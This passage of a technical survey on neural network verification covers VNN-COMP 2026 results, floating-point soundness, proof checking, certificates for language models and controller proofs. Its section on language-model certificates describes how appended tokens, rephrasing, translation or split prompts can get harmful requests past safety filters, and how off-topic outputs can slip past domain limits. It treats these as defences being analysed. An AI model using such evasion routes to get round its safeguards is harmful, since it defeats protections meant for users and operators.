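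On ImageNet, the adjustable-noise classifier reached a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. It beat an earlier adjustable-noise method at the first two radii, but that method reached 25.2% at radius 2. Ordinary smoothing with a diffusion denoiser and σ fixed at 0.5 reached 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1, but could certify nothing at radius 2. With σ fixed at 1, it reached 24.0% at radius 2 but only 47.8% at radius 0.5. Adjustable noise lets one classifier work over a wider range of radii, but at each radius tested, some fixed σ did better than this classifier.

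## How large a network verifiers can handle, and how reliable their answers are

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size, but its guarantee is statistical. For verifiers that analyse the network itself, the best evidence of how large a network they can handle comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. Its results also show how often these verifiers give wrong answers.

### The 2026 competition

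Thirteen tools took part in 2026. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours, so a benchmark with many instances allows little time for each. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Ten teams chose a machine whose graphics processor (GPU) has 24 GB of memory.

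A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout or an inconclusive result scores zero. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

Ladner and colleagues report that the regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400.

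Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, settling 3,108 instances with no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, whereas α,β-CROWN builds on a series of papers that began in 2018. Vibecheck combines known techniques, such as zonotopes and integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new.

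A deliberately basic entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much the advanced methods add. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs.

The winner's 94% does not predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new network. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants) and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. The people who propose a benchmark also choose and filter its instances. For the vision transformer benchmark, they removed pictures for which an attack found an adversarial example and those that a basic version of CROWN could easily certify. Another benchmark deliberately includes 18 instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. Some of these choices make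 the competition easier and others harder. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track.

### Why parameter count misleads

The table shows seven of the benchmarks, from the largest network to the smallest.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
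| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
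| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |

VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some allow changes to only one pixel, others to every input value. This shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but 18 instances are too few to show that it could certify most photographs at a useful radius.

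The vision transformers are hard to verify even at ε = 1/255, although the benchmark uses simplified versions with only two or three layers. A transformer computes from the picture how strongly each part should influence the others, so a verifier must bound products of numbers that all depend on the input, along with other nonlinear steps that a ReLU network does not have. These transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

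For ReLU networks, the difficulty of verification depends mostly on how many ReLUs are unstable, which can't be determined from the parameter count. Letting more inputs vary or increasing the radius usually makes more ReLUs unstable. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so input splitting works well on them. Many of their weights are also zero, which makes them less complex than a typical network with as many parameters.

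The radius matters just as much. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same label when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny angle. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances. In a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, the largest radius is fifteen times the smallest. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of its 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the properties.

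Training can matter more than any of these, as De Palma's two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design showed. Saying that a verifier "scales to" some number of parameters therefore means little without specifying the inputs, the radius and the training method.

### The memory bottleneck

Memory also limits the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. Bound propagation on a GPU is fast partly because the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds are in the GPU's memory. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 GB. In a test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, running CROWN on a network with one such layer took almost 27 GB, more than the competition's GPUs have.

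Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting the work across two GPUs, both borrowed from training large models. One of them, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the calculations. This halved the memory needed on each GPU to 13.5 GB, but in deeper networks their version replaces some of CROWN's bounds with much looser intervals.

The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, and the program assembles a layer's full matrix just before using it, then deletes the copy. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU. For a network with eight layers of 4,096 neurons, peak memory fell from 16.7 to 10.2 GB per GPU. The method saved almost no memory on networks with layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer.

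Splitting the weights over GPUs does not save memory in branch and bound. Most of the memory there holds α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, and the verifier stores a separate set for each of the thousands of cases it processes at once. For one MNIST network, the weights take up 1.5 MB, while the slopes for 4,096 simultaneous cases take up about 1.5 GB. Splitting the weights over two GPUs slightly increased the memory needed on each. Processing 512 cases at a time reduced the total to 212 MB, but the verifier then processed only an eighth as many cases in the same number of rounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs.

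### Rounding and deployed networks

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round after most operations. This rounding means the order of additions can change a sum.

An addition to the small network from the first section shows how much this can matter:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + 3·(1 − s), where s = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

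In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the new term is zero and every input in the square still has label A. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. This makes s equal to 0, which raises the output by 3 and changes the label of every input in the square to B.

A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its intervals. After the first addition, its interval would be 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, so it would bound s between 0 and 2, which includes the deployed network's value. But if it adds the same numbers in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, no step needs rounding, so it computes s as exactly 1 and proves the property. The property is true for the network in exact arithmetic but false for the deployed network.

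Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic without being sound for the deployed network. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help unless the deployed network also uses it. Parallel hardware makes the problem harder, because the order of operations can vary from one run to the next. The researchers built networks with hidden switches that change their behaviour depending on the precision or order of the calculations. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong answers on these networks.

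Two earlier attacks were narrower. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's 2021 attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Zombori and colleagues, also in 2021, exploited numerical errors in the verifier's integer-programming solver. Sound bound propagation does not have that weakness.

To plant a switch, an attacker has to tamper with the network and know a lot about where it will run. In a network trained without tampering, rounding probably matters mainly where two scores are almost equal. Rounding does affect results in practice. At the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

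One remedy is to run networks in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit. Another is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verification tools on such code, after earlier attempts had mixed results. It notes that the usual network file formats leave out details such as the number format. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on Lipschitz constants. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, offers floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, but its developers do not claim this for GPUs.

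### Planted counterexamples

Verifiers are also large programs with ordinary bugs, and a false claim of proof may go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, but these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built test problems with known counterexamples. They chose a random point inside the ε-ball around an input and trained the network to mislabel that point, while also training it on attacks to make it robust almost everywhere else. At the planted point, the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the correct one, because a larger margin would make the point easier for attacks to find. After training, they discarded any planted counterexample that a stronger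 attack could find. They also included ordinary instances so that developers could not assume every property was false.

The collection has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof for any instance with a hidden counterexample must have a bug. Zhou and colleagues found bugs this way in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

The 2026 competition included 60 instances of this kind. Vibecheck settled 53 without a mistake. α,β-CROWN settled 59 and received a penalty on the remaining one. This was its only penalty in the regular track, and its own team had proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

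### Wrong answers in 2025 and 2026

The next table shows how many wrong answers the organisers counted in the regular track. They scored the 2025 results twice, first requiring each counterexample to violate the property exactly and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, exact rule | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
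| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

These are not all false proofs, because the organisers also count missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. But the count leaves out any false proof for which no tool produces a valid counterexample.

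ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug like Marabou's in 2023. The competition results don't show which. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most instances with known counterexamples.

A tool can earn full points without proving anything. SobolBox runs the network on many sample inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2026 it got the maximum score on two benchmarks, including the lattice networks, because its answers were right.

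The two 2025 columns differ because of cases near the boundary between a true property and a false one. Suppose the property is that y stays below 2.5, and the largest possible y is 2.4999999. The property is true, but with a tolerance of one millionth, the input that produces this y would count as a counterexample. A verifier that had correctly proved the property would then receive a penalty.

The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof receives a penalty. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools receive no penalty. Ladner and colleagues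 call this a compromise, since the checking program also uses floating-point arithmetic.

### Proofs that another program can check

One way to catch false claims is to use a proof-producing verifier, which records the reasoning behind every proof so that a much simpler program, a proof checker, can confirm it. Only the checker then has to be trustworthy. Verifying the verifier itself would be more thorough, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers this close to infeasible for a mature tool.

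*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of such a proof, a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. Each case at the end of a branch has one multiplier for each constraint. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results, which must give a contradiction.

In the original small network, a counterexample needs y ≥ 2.5. When both ReLUs are active, y equals (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), or 2·x1. Multiplying the input limit x1 ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2. Together with y ≥ 2.5, this gives the contradiction 2.5 ≤ 2, so this case contains no counterexample. The checker only has to do the arithmetic, not find the multiplier 2. It repeats this check for the other cases and confirms that the cases together cover every possibility.

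Marabou can produce proofs of this kind. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), its original proof checker is part of Marabou. Researchers have since built a separate checker and formally proved it correct, making it the first such checker for neural network verification.

The main practical obstacle is the size of the proof, which grows with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. A full record of the drone controller proof, which has 1.47 billion cases, would be enormous.

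Zhou and colleagues add that each proof-producing method works with a particular verifier and cannot test most others. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, but its organisers call this a long-term goal.

A checker confirms only that the constraints contradict each other. If the verifier mistranslates the network into constraints, the checker could accept a valid proof about the wrong network. Even with a correct translation, a proof that assumes exact real arithmetic does not cover the rounding in the deployed network.

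## Certificates for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Most language models are transformers, a design that is hard to verify even in the tiny vision models of the 2026 competition. Nobody has a good definition of a small change to a sentence either, a problem that doesn't arise with pictures.

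### Why text does not fit the ε-ball

A single number ε can describe a set of photographs that look alike, but text has no equivalent. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while "Is this medicine safe for children?" and "Could my daughter take these tablets?" ask nearly the same thing without sharing a word. A limit on the number of changed words therefore includes some sentences that need a different answer and excludes some that need the same one.

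Words are also discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. A transformer begins by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019), and a verifier can define an ε-ball around that list. However, almost none of the points in the ball correspond to words. If the radius is small enough for a proof to succeed, the ball usually contains only the original word, so the proof covers no other sentence. Checking every sentence individually is infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can form about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences.

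Robustness is harder to define for a written reply than for a classifier's label, which either changes or stays the same. A reply can change in every word and still be right, or change in one word and become dangerous. Most certificates for text therefore cover classifiers, or only the next token. A proof that the top-ranked token stays the same covers one step of a reply, so a reply of 100 tokens needs 100 such proofs, even if the model always picks the top-ranked token.

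### Swapping words for synonyms

The first certificates for text replaced the ε-ball with a list of permitted substitutes for each word. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed an attacker to replace any number of words in a text with similar ones from these lists. If 20 words in a film review have three substitutes each, the review has 4²⁰ versions, about a trillion. Interval bound propagation covers them all in one pass. At each position, it takes the smallest and largest values of every embedding coordinate among the permitted words, then carries these limits through the network.

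Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, with "good" at (1, 3) and its substitutes "fine" and "great" at (2, 1) and (3, 2). Each coordinate ranges from 1 to 3, so the box also contains (3, 3), which matches no word. If a neuron in the first layer adds the two coordinates, the real words give 4, 3 and 5, but the box gives an upper bound of 6. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, published the same year by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, avoids this overestimate by using the smallest convex region that contains the permitted words, here a triangle with a word at each corner. A weighted sum is largest at a corner, so the upper bound on this neuron is exactly 5. Later layers still use intervals. The same method covers typing errors that replace single characters.

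Both groups trained their networks on interval bounds, because ordinary networks would have been too hard to certify. Jia and colleagues' network classified 75% of film reviews correctly when an attack program chose the word substitutions. An ordinary network classified only 8% correctly, and one trained on reviews with some words already swapped classified 35% correctly.

These proofs hold for every combination of listed substitutes in one text. An attacker can still use a word that isn't on the list, add or delete a word, or rewrite the sentence.

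One form of randomized smoothing doesn't need a list of allowed word substitutions. Suppose a classifier labels a 100-word review by a vote over random samples of five words, with the other 95 hidden. If an attacker changes three words, 85.6% of the possible samples contain none of those three, so the votes from those samples can't change. Each label's share of the vote can therefore move by at most 14.4 percentage points. With two labels, a label that starts with more than 64.4% of the vote still wins, whichever three words the attacker changes and whatever replaces them.

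Certified robustness to word changes is sometimes undesirable. Changing three words can turn a favourable review into a hostile one, and a certificate that covers three-word changes then guarantees that the classifier gets the new review wrong. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks.

### Boxes around sentence embeddings

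Paraphrases change too many words for a list of substitutes to cover, so some researchers define the permitted set by meaning. They use a language model to turn each sentence into one list of numbers, hoping that sentences with similar meanings end up close together. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method of this kind. Four of the researchers behind it also proposed safeNLP, the set of sentence classifiers that supplies almost a third of the instances in the 2026 competition.

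Ladner and colleagues describe the safeNLP benchmark, which has two classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. The other deals with medical questions, where a chatbot's bad advice could do harm. To build a verification problem, the proposers took a sentence from the class the classifier should recognise and generated variants with the same meaning. They altered characters and words, and had the language model Vicuna rewrite whole sentences. An existing model, Sentence-BERT, supplied the embeddings, which have 30 numbers each in the final benchmark. The permitted set is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The verifier must prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

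The classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. The two best tools settled all 1,080 boxes, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in the other 662. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entrant, also found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 boxes, so the more advanced methods helped only with the proofs. Tools still made mistakes on a network this small, and this benchmark accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58.

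Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a verified box and the set of sentences it is meant to represent. A 30-dimensional box has more than a billion corners, but only a few of its points are embeddings of the variants used to build it. A counterexample may therefore be a point that no sentence produces, in which case no user could trigger the fault. The box may also contain embeddings of sentences with a different meaning, for which the required label is wrong.

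The opposite error matters more for security. A new paraphrase may have an embedding outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The verifier can't rule this out, because it checks only the 4,000-parameter classifier and not Sentence-BERT, which computes the embeddings. An attacker may therefore be able to fool the classifier by wording the question in an unusual way, even if the classifier has no weakness inside the box.

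*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses similar boxes inside larger models, including GPT-2. It replaces words that come before a chosen token, records the numbers the model computes for that token at a given layer, and draws a box around them, so that the box follows the values the model really produces. The verifier analyses one transformer block at a time, taking a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and block. This avoids the looseness that builds up over many layers, but it does not bound the model's final output.

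### Bounds through attention

To certify a whole transformer, a verifier has to carry bounds through attention, the step in which each token collects information from others. For a given token, an attention head computes a score sᵢ for every token i that it can use. The scores become weights

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)),

and the head outputs the weighted sum of a list of numbers from each token.

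Two parts of this calculation loosen the bounds. The first is computing the scores, each of which is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. If one factor is 2 + t and the other is 2 − t, with t between −1 and 1, their product is 4 − t² and lies between 3 and 4. Interval arithmetic treats the factors as independent numbers between 1 and 3, so it gives a range from 1 to 9.

The exponentials then magnify any uncertainty in the scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.88. If each score could be off by 1, that weight lies between 0.50 and 0.98. If each could be off by 3, it lies between 0.02 and 0.9997, and the verifier can no longer determine which token gets more weight.

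In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues published the first method for verifying these networks. It extends CROWN-style linear bounds to attention. They tested it on sentiment classifiers with at most three layers and changed the embeddings of only one or two words at a time. DeepT (2021) uses zonotopes instead. According to Casadio and colleagues, it certifies larger radii, works on much larger networks, and is designed for attacks that swap synonyms.

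Researchers are still working on better enclosing shapes. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026), Huang, Wei and colleagues call the need for effective methods urgent. The developers of NeuralSAT followed in September 2026 with ZonoGPT (Duong, Le and Nguyen), a step towards verifying large GPT models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage.

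*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) first certifies the output of BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with two layers and 4.4 million parameters, then applies the same zonotope method to the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Bounding the scores of all 50,257 possible next tokens in the same detail would take too much computation, so the method builds its zonotope for only a limited number of them. With changes to the embeddings of up to ε = 0.002, which are far too small to turn one ordinary word into another, it certified the next token for 40% of 50 text samples.

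Even these certificates are weaker than proofs. The method relies on a safety factor to make its bounds wide enough, and a factor chosen because it passed tests could still fail on an untested input. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but tests revealed two false certificates. Raising the factor to 2 removed them, and no others appeared in 450 combinations of sample and radius.

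*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) examines GPT-2's attention heads one at a time, so errors don't build up over 12 layers. At a relative radius of 0.01, roughly a 1% change to the head's inputs, its method certified that one token dominates the head's attention in only two of 6,480 cases. GPT-2's attention scores are very sensitive to small input changes, and 94% of the cases fell in a range where every method compared had also given loose bounds on artificial heads.

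Long texts are a separate difficulty. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a fixed amount of memory forward. It measures how large a change to one token's embedding a verifier can certify when the prediction comes many tokens later. For a small network that classifies the sentiment of texts, the median certified radius for a token 1,024 steps back was less than 1/25,000 of the radius for an adjacent token. The zonotopes in that test were limited to 2,048 line segments. When the limit was raised to 16,384, the certified radius at the same distance was at least a tenth of the adjacent one for 76% of the documents. The network was the same in both tests, so much of the earlier drop in radius came from the bounds.

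Language models in use are far larger than any of these. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2, and can process texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Memory already limits verifiers on the much smaller networks that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested. But more memory would not help much with language models, because even on GPT-2 the bounds are too loose to certify the model against the replacement of a single word.

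### Filters and limits on what a model can output

Some guarantees avoid this problem by treating the language model as a black box. The proof is about a simple procedure placed around the model, so the model's size hardly matters.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) provides a certificate for a filter that detects harmful prompts. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful prompt past a filter by appending a string of apparently meaningless tokens. The paper's method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt as received, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the method rejects the prompt.

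If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the versions checked is the original prompt, so a filter that recognises the original as harmful will catch every such attack. With Llama 2 as the filter and d = 20, the certified detection rate on a collection of harmful prompts was above 90%, and the method also accepted more than 90% of harmless ones. Because Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each certificate covers about 10⁹⁰ possible endings.

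Other kinds of insertion take more work. In the table, the prompt has 120 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 2,211 |
| In any positions | about 4 × 10²² |

Checking more versions also makes the filter more likely to reject a harmless prompt, because deleting words can make an innocent question look harmful. The guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rephrases the request, translates it or divides it among several innocent-looking prompts, none of the versions will contain the original harmful prompt. The guarantee also does not cover harmful prompts that the filter would have missed even without added tokens.

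Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) limit the model's answers instead, in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*. Their method suits a chatbot with a narrow task, such as customer support. It adds a second, small language model, which has learned only from texts on the permitted topic and never sees the user's prompt. Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model answers prompt x with the text y, and G(y) the probability of the same text under the small model. When the main model produces an answer of N tokens, the system releases it only if

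L(y | x) ≤ cᴺ · G(y),

where c is a constant chosen in advance. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system refuses to answer. The probability that a user receives the answer y is therefore at most

T · cᴺ · G(y).

The prompt x does not appear in this bound, so it holds for every prompt, including any trick that nobody has discovered yet.

For example, let c be 16 and T be 1, and consider answers of 50 tokens. For an answer on the permitted topic, the main model might give each token a probability of 0.5 and the small model 0.1. The ratio is 5 per token, so the system releases the answer. Suppose an attacker gets the main model to write about something else. The main model may still give each token a probability of 0.5, but the small model gives perhaps 0.001. The ratio is 500 per token, so the system discards the answer. Whatever the prompt, the probability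 that the system releases this particular answer is at most 0.016⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁰.

In tests on several text datasets, including medical questions, Emde and colleagues obtained tight bounds on off-topic answers with few extra refusals. However, each certificate covers only one exact text. About 10²³⁵ different 50-token texts are possible with a vocabulary like GPT-2's, so a tiny bound on each does not by itself make it unlikely that some off-topic text gets through. The bound is also weak for short answers. In the example, it is 0.016 for a single token. The certificate also does not protect against harm within the permitted topic, such as a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose.

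### Statistical bounds over prompts

Another option is to replace the model with a simpler one that a verifier can analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a recurrent network with running totals can compute exactly what attention computes in a GPT-style transformer. It then approximates that network with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a number attached to each transition. A statistical test checks whether the automaton and the original model produce the same distribution of texts. If the automaton passes, researchers can study it in place of the model, even when the model's weights are secret. The formal guarantee applies only to a restricted kind of transformer, and such tests can miss differences in texts the model rarely produces.

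The simplest statistical guarantee needs no second model. Draw n prompts at random from a fixed distribution, run the model on each and count the harmful replies. If there are none, then with confidence 1 − α the true rate of harmful replies is at most

1 − α^(1/n).

If none of 10,000 sampled prompts produces a harmful reply, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.069% at α = 0.001. A service that answers a million similar prompts a day could still produce 690 harmful replies in that time. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take nearly seven billion prompts without a failure. Work on such limits, which recently includes *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), also uses methods that estimate the probability of rare outputs without waiting for them to occur.

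All of these limits are averages over the chosen distribution. They can help predict how often ordinary users will meet a failure if the test prompts resemble real ones. An attacker, however, doesn't draw prompts at random. If one prompt in a trillion makes the model fail, it has almost no effect on the average, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

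## Verified properties other than local robustness

Researchers also prove properties other than local robustness, mostly of small networks that perform physical tasks. A controller that steers an aircraft or balances a drone has few inputs, and its designers can often write down what must never happen.

### What the 2026 benchmarks require

Ladner and colleagues describe the properties that verifiers had to prove in the 2026 competition. The table sorts the 24 regular-track benchmarks by the kind of property.

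| Kind of property | Benchmarks | Instances | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed pixels | 8 | 975 | 28.9% |
| Robustness to a moved camera, a slanted digit or a reworded sentence | 3 | 1,252 | 37.1% |
| A requirement that comes from the network's task | 7 | 622 | 18.4% |
| A mixture of robustness and task requirements | 2 | 182 | 5.4% |
| Artificial problems for testing verifiers | 3 | 192 | 5.7% |
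| No description yet (malware classifiers) | 1 | 150 | 4.4% |

Local robustness is by far the most common property, making up 66% of the instances. Almost half of these come from one benchmark, the boxes around sentence embeddings. Without that benchmark, local robustness makes up 50% of the instances and task requirements 27%, so researchers still work on other properties too.

Five of the seven benchmarks with task requirements have networks with at most six inputs. In one of the two exceptions, a network proposes generator settings for an electricity grid with a given demand. The verifier must prove that small changes in demand never make these settings violate physical limits, such as the capacity of a power line, by more than a set tolerance. The other exception covers networks inside computer systems, such as one that predicts where a database stores a record, and the verifier must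 bound the prediction error.

Some of the networks with few inputs still process images. One steers a taxiing aircraft from camera pictures. Physical requirements are hard to state in terms of so many pixels, so earlier researchers put an image generator in front of the controller, and the benchmark reuses the combined network. It has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier can work with positions and angles instead of pixels, but its proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, not everything a real camera might capture.

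### Proofs that cover every state of a controller

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a system, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses an action. Designers want a guarantee for the whole flight, but a verifier analyses a calculation of fixed length. A Lyapunov function allows a proof about one step to cover a run of any length. It gives every state x a number V(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If one step of the system lowers V from every state with V(x) below some limit c, then a system that starts in this region never leaves it, and under mild conditions it settles at the target.

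For example, let the state be a single number x with target 0, and let each step add the controller's output u to x. The controller is

u = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x),

which always equals −x/2, and the Lyapunov function is V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the distance from 0. Each step halves x and so halves V. The controller, the addition and V consist only of weighted sums and ReLUs, so they fit together into one larger ReLU network that outputs the drop in V. The verifier has to prove that this output is positive for every x except 0.

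The LSNC-ReLU benchmark applies this method to a simulated drone with six state variables. The whole network has 275 parameters. Each of the 80 instances covers the states for which V lies between two values. The benchmark uses a small ReLU network trained to approximate the drone's physics, which keeps the problem free of trigonometric functions. A proof therefore applies to the approximate physics, and extending it to the exact equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

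A second benchmark, cersyve, uses safety certificates instead. A network marks some states as safe, and the verifier must prove that, within a bounded space, every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and the next step from it leads to another marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state always satisfies the constraint. The control tasks have two to six state variables, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

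The number of state variables limits this approach more than network size does. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for twelve. Bound propagation can often verify a large box in one step, but the drone proof by Zhou and colleagues still needed 1.47 billion cases.

### An aircraft system that failed in closed loop

Each ACAS Xu property that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 concerns a single advisory. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision. This is a closed-loop question because each advisory changes the aircraft's position and therefore the networks' next input.

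They made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Round positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they reach the networks. The networks then receive only a finite number of different inputs, so running them replaces analysing their layers.
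2. Divide all the collision states, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation, into groups. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Keep only the grid cells for which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat this until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, replay the encounter without rounding to check that the collision is real.

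The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, which starts turning as soon as the system becomes active but cannot get away in time. A wider operating range might prevent this. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into danger. In a third encounter, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

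The 2017 proofs remain valid, but a network that never wrongly advises "clear of conflict" can still advise a turn too late or in the wrong direction.

Simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none.

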